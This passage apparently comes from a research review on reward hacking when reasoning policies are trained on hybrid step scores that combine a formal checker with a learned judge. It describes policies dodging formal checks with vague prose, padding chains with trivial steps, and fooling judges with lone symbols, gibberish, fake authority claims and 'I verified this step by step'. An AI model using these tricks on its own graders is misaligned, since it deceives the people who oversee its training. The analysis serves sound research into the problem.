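People also write steps too loosely to check formally, often for good reasons. Good proofs skip routine details and combine small steps, so a policy will have been trained on plenty of such wording before any reinforcement learning. A vague step is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned to exploit the score.

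Vagueness can also lower the score a step gets from the judge. The calculations above assume that the judge passes vague and precise prose at the same rates. If the judge marked down unexplained claims enough to lower b to 0.80, correct steps would no longer gain from avoiding the checker, but wrong steps would still gain unless d fell to 0.

The assumed rates are more plausible for claims that are hard both to formalize and to judge than for the simple shop-price problem.

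### What weakens the incentive

GRPO can only compare wordings that the policy writes. If 5% of its versions of a step are in prose, about 34% of groups of eight contain both wordings. At 1%, about 8% do. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular phrase. Phrases that were rare at the start usually had less influence on training. But rarity is not a reliable defence, since the Qwen model switched to Chinese even though the verifier rejected almost all of its correct answers at first.

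The penalty on drift from the starting model also limits the effect. In its standard form, training maximizes the reward minus β times a measure of the drift. For a single choice between two wordings, the best policy under this rule multiplies the starting odds of prose by exp(premium/β). With a premium of 0.35 and β = 0.1, a prose share of 5% grows to 64%. With β = 0.35, it grows only to 13%. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes these figures, but a stronger penalty still means less drift.)

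The same penalty on drift also holds back a useful new habit that earns equal reward. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no correction based only on the policy and the verifier's verdicts, including a penalty on drift, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing correct responses. Guaranteeing that improvement requires other information about which accepted responses are correct.

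Best-of-N applies weaker pressure than training. If 5% of chains use the prose wording, at most 34% of best-of-8 selections can use it, even if the score always prefers it. Selection doesn't update the model, so the share of chains using that wording is still 5% on the next question.

The higher reward for avoiding the formal check also depends on a judge's score replacing the formal one. *Rubric as Reward* uses separate criteria for answers, steps checked by the SMT solver Z3, and qualities that need judgment, such as completeness, so a step that avoids Z3 does not get a judge's score in its place. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO under five reward conditions and found that training improved the machine-checkable criteria but degraded the softer ones. Because the criteria are separate, this result does not contradict the argument that avoiding a formal check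 can raise a step's reward, but it does show that a policy will not always drift towards whatever is hardest to check.

### Whether vague steps cost too much accuracy

The main objection to this argument is that vague reasoning should lead to worse answers. A model that writes "equal percentages balance out" skips the calculation 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P, which would probably have exposed the mistake. If correct final answers also earn a reward, training should favour explicit steps.

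Suppose the policy gets a step right 70% of the time when it writes prose. At the assumed rates, its prose steps score 0.77 on average. An explicit step's average score is 0.80 times its chance of being correct, so writing explicitly would have to raise accuracy from 70% to 96% to match the prose score. If prose steps were correct more than 75% of the time, explicit steps would score lower on average even if they were all correct, because the checker rejects a fifth of correct steps.

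Rewarding the final answer as well makes explicit writing much more attractive. Suppose the step and the answer count equally, and the answer is right exactly when the step is. Prose then earns 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.735. An explicit step earns the same if it is right about 82% of the time, which is 12 percentage points more often than prose. That seems achievable for arithmetic, where writing out the calculation helps a lot, but less so for a step that needs an idea the policy lacks.

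In a longer chain, moving a single step from the formal check to the judge raises the reward by less. If the score averages five steps and gives that average the same weight as the final answer, moving one wrong step adds 0.35/5 = 0.07 to the average. The move then lowers the total reward only if it reduces the chance of a correct answer by more than 7 percentage points, or 3 points if the step is correct. Moving every step to the judge restores the full gain. For a policy that gets 70% of its steps right in either wording, that gain averages 0.21, so accuracy on the final answer would have to fall by more than 21 points before the reward dropped.

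Vague wording often harms accuracy least where it raises the reward most. If the policy would get a step wrong in either wording, vagueness does little further harm to the answer and raises the reward by 0.35. If the policy would get the step right, vagueness can lose a useful intermediate result and raises the reward by only 0.15.

Training on final answers can also leave much of the reasoning unsound. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), which introduced PRoSFI, includes a model trained only on final answers. That model answered 91% of a hard set of logic problems correctly, but a GPT model rated only 22% of its outputs as sound. The ratings may be harsh or mistaken, but so large a gap suggests that rewarding answers does little to make many of the steps sound.

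GRPO weakens that pressure further. When the eight answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the answer reward is the same for every chain and cancels out, so the step scores determine which chains are reinforced. A policy with 91% accuracy on every question would get all eight answers right in about 47% of groups, and the share is higher if some questions are easier than others. The training method in *VeriGate* (2026) uses a PRM only in groups where the answer reward gives no signal. If a hybrid score replaced the PRM, nothing in those groups would offset the route premium.

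Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional accurate rewards could correct a faulty verifier. In one setting, the faulty verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin that way but still mostly reasoned correctly, and the faulty reward only limited its progress. In another, the word was "python", and the model learned to write code with an invented output, which drove its accuracy to almost zero. The researchers then alternated the faulty verifiers with an accurate one. Using the accurate verifier once every ten training steps mostly restored progress in the "Certainly" setting, but they had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse in the "python" setting.

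In most cases the model kept the behaviour that the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers. With a hybrid score, a reward for correct answers could likewise protect accuracy without stopping the policy from wording its steps to avoid the checker.

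## What policies did when a learned judge backed up a strict checker

The training experiment closest to a hybrid step score scored final answers instead of steps. Huang and colleagues, who measured how many correct answers rule-based programs reject, also used a learned judge to back up such a program and trained policies on the combined verdict. The policy became more accurate with some judges, but with another it learned to answer in gibberish, even though that judge had scored better in ordinary tests than the model it was built from.

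### A second chance for rejected answers

The judge checks only the answers that a rule-based program has rejected, comparing each with the answer key to decide whether to accept it.

Some of those rejections are mistakes. In one example, the program marks the policy's answer of 45° wrong because the key gives the angle as π/4. The worst program, which does little more than match strings, rejected 22% of correct answers on a hard dataset called Skywork-OR1. Hugging Face's Math Verifier, which the researchers used in training, can parse mathematical notation. It accepted 88% of correct answers on the same data and about 94% on DeepScaleR, the dataset for the main runs. It also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers.

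The second chance recovers some of these answers, but it gives wrong answers another opportunity to pass as well. If the rules pass a share e of wrong answers, and the judge passes a share d of the wrong answers that reach it, the share that passes overall is

e + (1 − e) · d

When e is close to zero, this is nearly e + d, the sum of the two false-acceptance rates. With the rates assumed earlier for steps (e = 0 and d = 0.35), 35% of wrong answers pass, the same as with the judge alone.

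Under this design, a policy earns no extra reward for steering wrong answers around the rules, because the judge checks them either way. But the policy can still gain by finding wrong answers that the judge will pass.

### The judge that looked better

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using eight answers per question and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They compared three judges with about 1.5 billion parameters each. The untrained judge was a small general reasoning model from DeepSeek. The fine-tuned judge was the same model after further training on about 20,000 examples in which its verdict had agreed with GPT-4o's. The third, general-verifier, was a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers.

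The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then untrained judge | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
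| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the untrained judge improved results by 2.3 points over the rules alone and increased training time by about a quarter. The gain from general-verifier was largest on the science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers.

Training with the fine-tuned judge went badly, even though it was more accurate than the untrained one. In tests on answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recovered from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. To see why training went badly, the researchers had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The reward and GPT-4o's grades agreed until about iteration 450. Then the reward jumped, GPT-4o's grades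 fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The 55.6 in the table doesn't reflect this collapse because it comes from the run's best checkpoint. The reward and GPT-4o's grades also diverged at around step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions.

The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. When asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, which is 0.3, the policy answered "{". The judge misread this as the set {0.3}, treated a one-element set as equivalent to its element, and accepted the answer.

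No rule matches "{" to 0.3, so answers like this one always went to the judge. GRPO can make them common quickly. The habit could start on questions that the policy can't solve, where a single "{" that the judge passes would be the only answer in its group that GRPO reinforces. This is an inference from how GRPO works, because the published curves show only averages.

### Why ordinary tests missed the weakness

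The tests before training used mistakes that language models ordinarily make. On DeepScaleR, the scores of a random baseline suggest that roughly one in ten rejected answers was correct. Out of 100 rejected answers, the untrained judge would then pass about 5 of the 10 correct ones and 2 of the 90 wrong ones, and the fine-tuned judge would pass about 6 and 3. Both judges passed only 2 or 3% of ordinary errors, far below the 35% assumed for steps. The policy still learned to make errors that the judge passed, because training reinforces such errors even when they are rare among ordinary answers.

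Huang and colleagues then wrote 13 kinds of fake answers for 471 questions and counted how often each judge accepted one. The table shows the percentage accepted for four of these kinds. A "claim of authority" is a sentence such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct", and a "claimed check" is a statement that someone has verified the answer step by step.

| Judge | Lone symbol | Gibberish | Claim of authority | Claimed check | Average of all 13 |
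|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge (1.5B) | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned judge (1.5B) | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (72B) | 18.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| xVerify (3B) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

These rates don't predict the training results very well either. The untrained judge accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet no policy exploited this weakness. The researchers suspect that their policies were too weak to discover it. The policies may also, by chance, never have written gibberish.

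When a judge scores steps, the most worrying column is probably the claimed check, an answer such as "I verified this step by step." That sentence looks absurd as a final answer but would be unremarkable in a chain of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, accepted 77.9% of such answers, and the 72-billion-parameter version accepted more than a third.

The most robust judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades at every checkpoint they reported, up to step 550. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7%, against 15.3% for the best checkpoint with rules alone. The researchers think that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence a judge. That's plausible, but xVerify was also twice the size of the judge that failed and was trained on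 different data, so a single run can't isolate the cause.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) argue almost the opposite, that reward models are prone to hacking when they score without reasoning first. The two positions may be compatible, because xVerify only has to compare a short answer with a key, which takes little reasoning, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues have in mind reward models that rate a response without a key. A step judge also has no key.

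Their training results favour strong judges. They trained four models with at most 8 billion parameters on questions whose answers are objects such as matrices and piecewise functions, and accuracy on their benchmark rose by 7 to 18 points. The strongest judge they tried, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the best results. They also collected 168 answers on which the Hugging Face program and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and o3 was right about 94% of them. In separate experiments, a judge trained on the policy's own outputs worked better than larger judges that had only been prompted. Such training addresses part of the problem Huang and colleagues had, since their judge was trained on another model's answers, but it may not be enough if the policy later produces outputs that were absent from the judge's training data.

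### How often judges pass wrong steps

A judge that grades final answers can compare them with an answer key, so it should be fairly hard to fool, but a judge that grades steps usually has to assess them without one.

The most detailed measurements come from Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians labeled all 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong, and 29 models then labeled the same steps. The study didn't train a policy, so none of the steps had been optimized to fool a judge.

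| Judge | Correct steps passed (%) | Wrong steps passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 86 |

The illustrative judge used earlier, which passes 95% of correct steps and 35% of wrong ones, has pass rates close to those of gpt-oss-120B. If the formal checker passed no wrong steps, the route premium for a wrong step would be 0.21 with GPT-5 as the judge and 0.78 with the 72-billion-parameter PRM. Weaker judges pass nearly everything, so they rarely reject correct steps but miss most errors.

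The labels make these judges look more lenient than they are, because a step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, even when the inference itself is sound. A formal checker that takes its premises from earlier steps would also pass many such steps. But the judges missed some obvious errors too. For example, one open model accepted a general claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved for only a single input.

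Judges also miss simple arithmetic errors. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a solution that simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the right result is x + 59. Qwen3-8B repeated the working and approved it. The researchers found that they could make such judges stricter by shifting the model's internal activations just before it assesses each step. Applying the shift to every solution caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. They reduced this problem by using a small probe to predict whether a solution is correct, then making the judge more lenient or stricter accordingly. During training, the policy might learn to fool the probe as well.

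Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high increased its combined score for passing correct steps and catching wrong ones from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement. This is a problem for training, where the judge has to rate an enormous number of steps and quick verdicts take much less compute. Judges also caught errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, than in those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fixed judge may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors as the policy improves.

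Judges from 2026 don't appear to have solved the problem. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on whole solutions from Hard2Verify. Claude Fable 5.1 had a balanced accuracy of 86.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored a little lower. A year earlier, Pandit and colleagues had reported 89.7% for GPT-5. The prompts differed, so newer models aren't necessarily worse judges, but there is no sign of a large improvement. Balanced accuracy also averages errors of leniency and harshness, and it doesn't give the share of wrong steps passed.

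Research-level proofs seem even harder to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that three checking set-ups built on GPT-5.4 and a Codex model, including one that checked the text sentence by sentence, repeatedly approved invalid proofs. An agent with a stricter procedure, which included auditing the outside theorems a proof relied on, found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of 11 valid ones. The sample is tiny, but careful procedure evidently matters as well as the model.

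Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use Lean to train the judge rather than to score the policy. A Claude model writes each proof step in both prose and Lean, and the result of the Lean check becomes the label for the prose step. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on these labels reached 66.4% balanced accuracy on olympiad proofs. The same model trained on human step labels reached 57.0% and accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct.

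Judges trained this way may also learn to reject good steps. Claude Opus 5 audited steps that Lean had rejected and that a model had classified as mathematical errors. In each of the two largest error classes, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound. One disputed step compresses an induction into one long sentence, claiming that any large enough set of certain numbers can be split into matching pairs with at most 512 left over. Lean rejected the formal version, but Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the prose. The claim is true because one can keep removing matching pairs until no more than 512 numbers remain, so accepting the step is arguably the better verdict. Some of the measured leniency of judges is disagreement about how much a step has to spell out.

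### Training on a step judge's scores

The passing rates above come from steps that nobody had optimized. *VeriGate* also includes training runs in which a policy learned from a step judge. In one, the reward was the product of a PRM's step scores, with no check on the final answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for ordinary training on final answers. During training on a set of hard problems, the PRM's score rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The resulting solutions received an average score of 0.51 from that PRM but only 0.03 from a different one.

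The damage depended heavily on the policy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of reward lost less than one point on MATH-500. The experiments don't explain the difference.

VeriGate counts the PRM's step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, which resembles giving the whole group a second chance. Before training, the smaller model got every answer in the group wrong on about 46% of MATH problems, so the judge had a lot of influence. These are also the problems on which a gibberish answer could have started to spread in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

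The smaller policy scored 41.6% on MATH-500 with VeriGate, slightly better than with final answers alone. Without the rule that limits when the PRM is used, the score fell to 34.0%. On the hard problems, the second PRM rated VeriGate's solutions at 0.14, compared with 0.03 for those of the policy trained on PRM scores alone. But both policies answered fewer than 2% of those problems correctly, so the evidence for better reasoning there depends entirely on the second PRM, which is itself a learned judge.

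In all of these runs, the strict check applied only to the final answer. Rewording a step could change its PRM score but couldn't help it avoid a formal check, because the steps weren't formally checked.

### The experiment that is missing

No published run appears to have trained a policy on a hybrid step score and tracked how many of the policy's steps reached the formal checker. Safe and LogicReward both leave reinforcement learning to future work. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using their judges as reward models but haven't done so.

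Several related projects use part of this set-up. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), Lean's check of each line of a proof contributes to the reward, but the policy writes formal proofs, so it can't resort to prose. The policy in PRoSFI writes its steps in a structured form from which formal tools can extract the claims, leaving much less room for evasive wording.

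Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, because their policy mixes ordinary prose with formal checks and sees the results as it works. They had found that formal tools disproved 39.3% of the steps even in chains with correct answers, though some of those failures may come from bad translations. But their reward depends on the final answer, the format and the use of tools, and no learned judge scores the steps. The reward also deducts points for formal checks beyond a set number, so a policy could check less to avoid the penalty rather than to hide errors.

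An experiment would have to separate evasion from ordinary changes in style, because models often change how they write during training, and that alone could reduce the share of formalized steps. If the route premium drives evasion, wrong steps should shift from the checker to the judge faster than correct ones. Testing this would require independent correctness labels for a sample of steps throughout training, including steps that never reached the checker. It would also require a comparison run in which steps that avoid the checker get no credit. If wrong steps shifted to the judge just as quickly in that run, the extra reward could not be the cause.

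## Padding a chain with steps that are easy to check

Besides hiding a wrong step from the formal checker, a policy can raise its score by padding the chain with trivial steps such as "0.8P = 0.8P". How much the padding helps depends on the aggregation rule, which combines the step scores into one score for the chain.

### One wrong step among five

Suppose a chain has four correct steps that each score 1 and one wrong step that scores 0. The policy then adds fifteen trivial steps, which each score 1.

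| Aggregation rule | Original chain | With 15 trivial steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 19 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |

If step scores are summed, a trivial step can add as much as the step that solves the problem, so padding raises the score even when the chain contains no mistake. If they are averaged, padding raises the score only when some step has lost marks, because a perfect chain scores 1 at any length. Each added step also raises the average by less than the one before. In a five-step chain that averages 0.80, the first trivial step raises the average to 0.83, while the fifteenth raises it only from 0.947 to 0.950.

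GRPO undoes much of that protection. If seven chains in a group of eight score 0.80 and the eighth is the same chain with one trivial step added, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65. Adding fifteen trivial steps would give it the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. Once most chains contain one extra step, a chain with two gets an advantage in the same way. In practice, random errors in the scores would eventually outweigh such small differences.

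Steps that are sure to pass score 1, so adding them changes neither the product nor the minimum of the step scores. If every step scores 0 or 1, the two rules agree, since both give 1 when every step passes and 0 otherwise. They differ when a judge gives scores in between. Five sound steps that score 0.9 each have a minimum of 0.9 but a product of 0.59, and twenty such steps have a product of 0.12. A policy trained on the product can therefore gain by merging steps. If the judge also gives 0.9 to one long step containing all five, the product rises from 0.59 to 0.9. The merged step is also harder to check formally.

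### Why a formal checker makes padding safer

With a learned judge, every added step carries a small risk of being wrongly rejected. If the judge passes 95% of correct steps, as assumed earlier, it would pass all fifteen trivial steps only 46% of the time. Padding would still raise the expected score from 0.80 to about 0.91 if the step scores are averaged. If they are combined by a product or a minimum, one wrong rejection could reduce a good chain's score to 0.

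A judge could also mark a step down for being pointless, though current PRMs aren't good at this. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested their PRM on PRMBench, a benchmark of different kinds of reasoning errors. It scored 70.2 on soundness but only 52.2 on simplicity, the category that covers redundant steps.

A formal checker removes most of the risk of padding. Translators and provers handle trivial arithmetic very reliably, and Lean doesn't test for relevance, so "0.8P = 0.8P" is as likely to pass as any step can be. Safe even requires a theorem for such a step. The 80% pass rate assumed for correct steps is an average over easy and hard ones, but a policy can pad with the easiest.

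Padding can also hide the fact that a step has avoided the formal check. Suppose a chain has five steps, and the policy words the one doubtful step so that it goes to the judge instead of Lean. Lean then checks four of the five steps, or 80%. If the policy adds fifteen trivial steps that Lean can check, Lean checks 19 of 20, or 95%. Someone monitoring the share of formally checked steps would see an improvement, even though Lean still doesn't check the doubtful step.

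Rewarding correct final answers protects less against padding than against vague wording, because adding a step like "0.8P = 0.8P" leaves every useful calculation in place.

### A 19-step solution that became 39 steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw padding develop during training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 mathematics problems, with sixteen solutions per problem. Their checker was a learned 14-billion-parameter PRM that wrote a rationale for each step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and ended with a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. There was no formal checker, so the policy could exploit only the PRM.

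One of their four reward designs was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × verdict

If the verdict is "no", padding raises the score of the five-step chain above from 0.32 to 0.38. That gain is small next to the 0.6 that depends on the verdict. But when all sixteen solutions to a problem get the same verdict, it cancels out, and only the share of correct steps counts.

The reward and the average number of steps both rose steadily during training. The researchers compare two solutions to a problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps after 80 training updates and in 39 steps after 270. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70. The earlier one converts the two numbers to ordinary notation in two steps. The later one takes nine, one of which is only the remark that 97 is "another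 number in base b".

The longer solution also mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the PRM detected this error, the score would fall by 0.4/39, or about 0.010, compared with 0.021 in a 19-step solution.

This design had the lowest accuracy of the four on a combined test of MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A reward based on the verdict alone reached 41.1%. The other two designs, which also used step scores, reached 41.2% and 44.0%, so step scores don't always harm training. Rahman and colleagues attribute the poor result to padding. The rising step counts fit that explanation, but a comparison of final accuracies can't prove it.

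The design that reached 44.0% starts with the advantage that the verdict gives the whole solution. It keeps a positive advantage only on steps marked correct and a negative one only on steps marked incorrect. This design uses no average that padding could raise, yet without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew even more dramatically. The researchers attribute this to the PRM, which performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect. Padding may therefore make the judge less accurate as well as dilute its verdicts. A formal checker that takes one step at a time should be less affected, but a hybrid score still relies on a judge for the steps that the checker can't handle.

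The most extreme padding appeared in runs that rewarded the verdict without format rules. The policies learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one they could solve. In one case, the policy answered 2.5 to a question about walking speed whose correct answer was 204. It then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and repeated the multiplication, and the PRM gave the whole response a perfect score. Accuracy on the benchmarks fell to almost zero.

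The researchers stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. A formal checker wouldn't have helped, because the matrix arithmetic was correct. But the format rule still lets the policy put irrelevant steps before the answer.

### Collapse into a single step

The design that reached 41.2% divides the reward by the number of steps, K, so each correct step earns 1/K and each incorrect step earns −1/K. Without a step penalty, the policy learned to put its entire solution into one step, the opposite of the padding that this division seems suited to prevent.

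Any fully correct chain earns a total of 1 under this rule, but subtracting the average step reward from every step introduces a bias. Suppose a group contains two fully correct solutions, one written as a single step and the other as five. The six step rewards are 1 and five times 0.2, so their average is 1/3. The single-step solution has this average subtracted once and ends with 1 − 1/3 ≈ +0.67, while the five-step solution has it subtracted five times and ends with 1 − 5/3 ≈ −0.67. Training then discourages the five-step solution, although it is just as good.

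The PRM added to the problem because it tried to split the single step into segments and typically marked the first one correct, which was enough for a positive reward.

Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse with a baseline that also subtracted an average once per step. Their system started a new step at every blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one of these unbroken solutions, the policy was finding a median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It took one of the longer sides to be 32 and answered √545 instead of 30. The researchers prevented the collapse by calculating the baseline per token instead of per step.

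In both experiments, the policy decided where each step ended. Safe uses a separate model to set these boundaries, and the survey by Liu and colleagues describes ASPRM, which sets them using a model's confidence. Either approach removes the easiest way to merge steps, but a policy can still put several claims into one sentence.

### Summed credit and steps that only plan

Summing rewards can also favour steps that attempt nothing. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. Cheng and colleagues show this in a real solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. Steps 1 to 3 plan the work and steps 4 to 9 carry it out. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong.

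| Step | PRM score | Summed credit | Credit by approximate minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed credit, every planning step gains and every solving step loses, including step 4, which the PRM rated at 0.90. A policy trained this way learns to plan without solving. One policy, asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms, wrote seven steps with titles such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value" but never computed a value. A plan is rarely false, so a PRM that checks for errors is unlikely to reject it. In a hybrid score, the judge would usually evaluate such steps.

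PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, bases credit on the worst step instead. If step w has the lowest score, then

credit of step t = the score of step w, if t ≤ w
credit of step t = 0, if t > w

The steps before the worst one share its credit because they led to it. Later steps get nothing because they can't change the minimum.

PURE approximates this rule by giving each score r_i a weight proportional to exp(−r_i/T) and then summing as usual. Low scores get the most weight, and a smaller T brings the result closer to the true minimum. In the last column of the table, which uses T = 1, all nine steps lose credit, and the first wrong step loses the most.

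How much padding raises the weighted total depends on T. For the chain with one wrong step in five, adding fifteen trivial steps at T = 1 raises the total from 0.60 to 0.87, so the approximation still rewards padding. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the total stays below 0.001 with or without the added steps. PURE also doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify this small difference.

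### What minimum scoring achieved

With summed credit, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% for the untrained model. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

Minimum credit remained stable for more than 200 updates. The researchers report an average of 49.3% for the PRM alone and 48.3% for rewarding final answers, but the five scores they list for the PRM also average 48.3%, so the two methods appear to have tied. Training on PRM scores reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many updates as rewarding final answers. The best average, 53.3%, came from combining the PRM with known answers for 10% of the problems. Most of that gain comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the combined method solved 33 of 40 questions and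 the PRM alone solved 24. The combination also did best with two other base models, by 2 to 3 points.

Minimum credit delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the run with the PRM alone, the PRM's scores rose around update 270 while correctness fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM processes a response from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Every run that relied only on the PRM ended this way.

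The same weakness would affect a formal checker. A chain consisting only of "0.8P = 0.8P" contains no false step, so it scores 1 whether the checker takes the average, product or minimum of the step scores. Aggregation rules determine how much a mistake lowers the score, but none of them requires the chain to solve the problem. A reward for the final answer does, which probably explains why known answers for only 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to keep the combined run stable.

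### Scores that can only fall

Padding also stops raising the score if steps can lose points but never earn them. For example, if a designer subtracts one point per step from the summed score, a correct step contributes 0 and a wrong one −1. The chain in the first table then scores −1 with or without its fifteen trivial steps.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded version of this idea. Its model estimates h_t, the probability that step t is where the reasoning first goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is log(1 − h_t), which is never above zero. The step rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole chain is right. A step with no risk of error adds 0, and a step with a 10% risk subtracts about 0.11. Five steps with that risk subtract 0.53 in total, and twenty subtract 2.11.

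They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward and on two other step scorers, an ordinary PRM and a method called PQM. With both of the others, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the responses became repetitive. One solution kept repeating the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms" until the text broke down into fragments of words. Their own reward remained stable, and the model trained on it scored 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for the PRM and 72.0% for PQM. None of these rewards used a formal checker or an answer key.

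A score that can only fall should encourage short chains, since the policy can't lose points on steps it doesn't write. Responses did become very short when Zhang and colleagues took logarithms of the ordinary PRM's scores. But responses also became very short with a variant of the researchers' own reward that gave 1 − h_t for each step. Those rewards are positive, so each added step raises the total, which should lead to longer chains. The aggregation rule is therefore not the only influence on length. The researchers attribute their method's stability to the link between its step rewards and the probability of a correct answer, but their tests don't show why the positive version failed.

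### What the usual remedies leave open

The most direct remedy is a fixed penalty for each step. Rahman and colleagues mention step penalties but don't give a formula, so this example subtracts 0.01 per step from an averaged score. For the chain with one mistake in five steps, adding trivial steps raises the score until the chain reaches ten steps, when another would raise the average by only 0.009. Preventing any padding of this chain would require a penalty above 0.033. But a fully correct ten-step solution would then score about 0.17 less than a fully correct five-step one, which would reward the policy for merging steps or skipping explanations. A chain with two mistakes in five steps gains twice as much from its first trivial step, so no single penalty suits every chain.

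A cap on length is simpler, but it has to be high enough for the hardest problems, which leaves the policy room to pad its responses to easier ones. The policies in *ScalePRM* could write at most 2,048 tokens per response, and their step counts still rose. Trivial steps are short, so many of them fit under a token limit. A limit on the number of steps again encourages the policy to merge steps.

Repetition filters miss padding that is reworded. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores while still rewarding correct final answers. At update 361, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass as correct, and by update 365 training had collapsed. The researchers tried giving no reward to responses in which a program detected repeated strings of text, but the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program missed, and training still collapsed.

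Comparing formal statements instead of text would catch some rewordings, since two sentences with the same meaning should produce similar theorems. It wouldn't catch a series of different trivial statements, such as 1 + 1 = 2 followed by 1 + 2 = 3. There are infinitely many of these, and Lean can prove each one.

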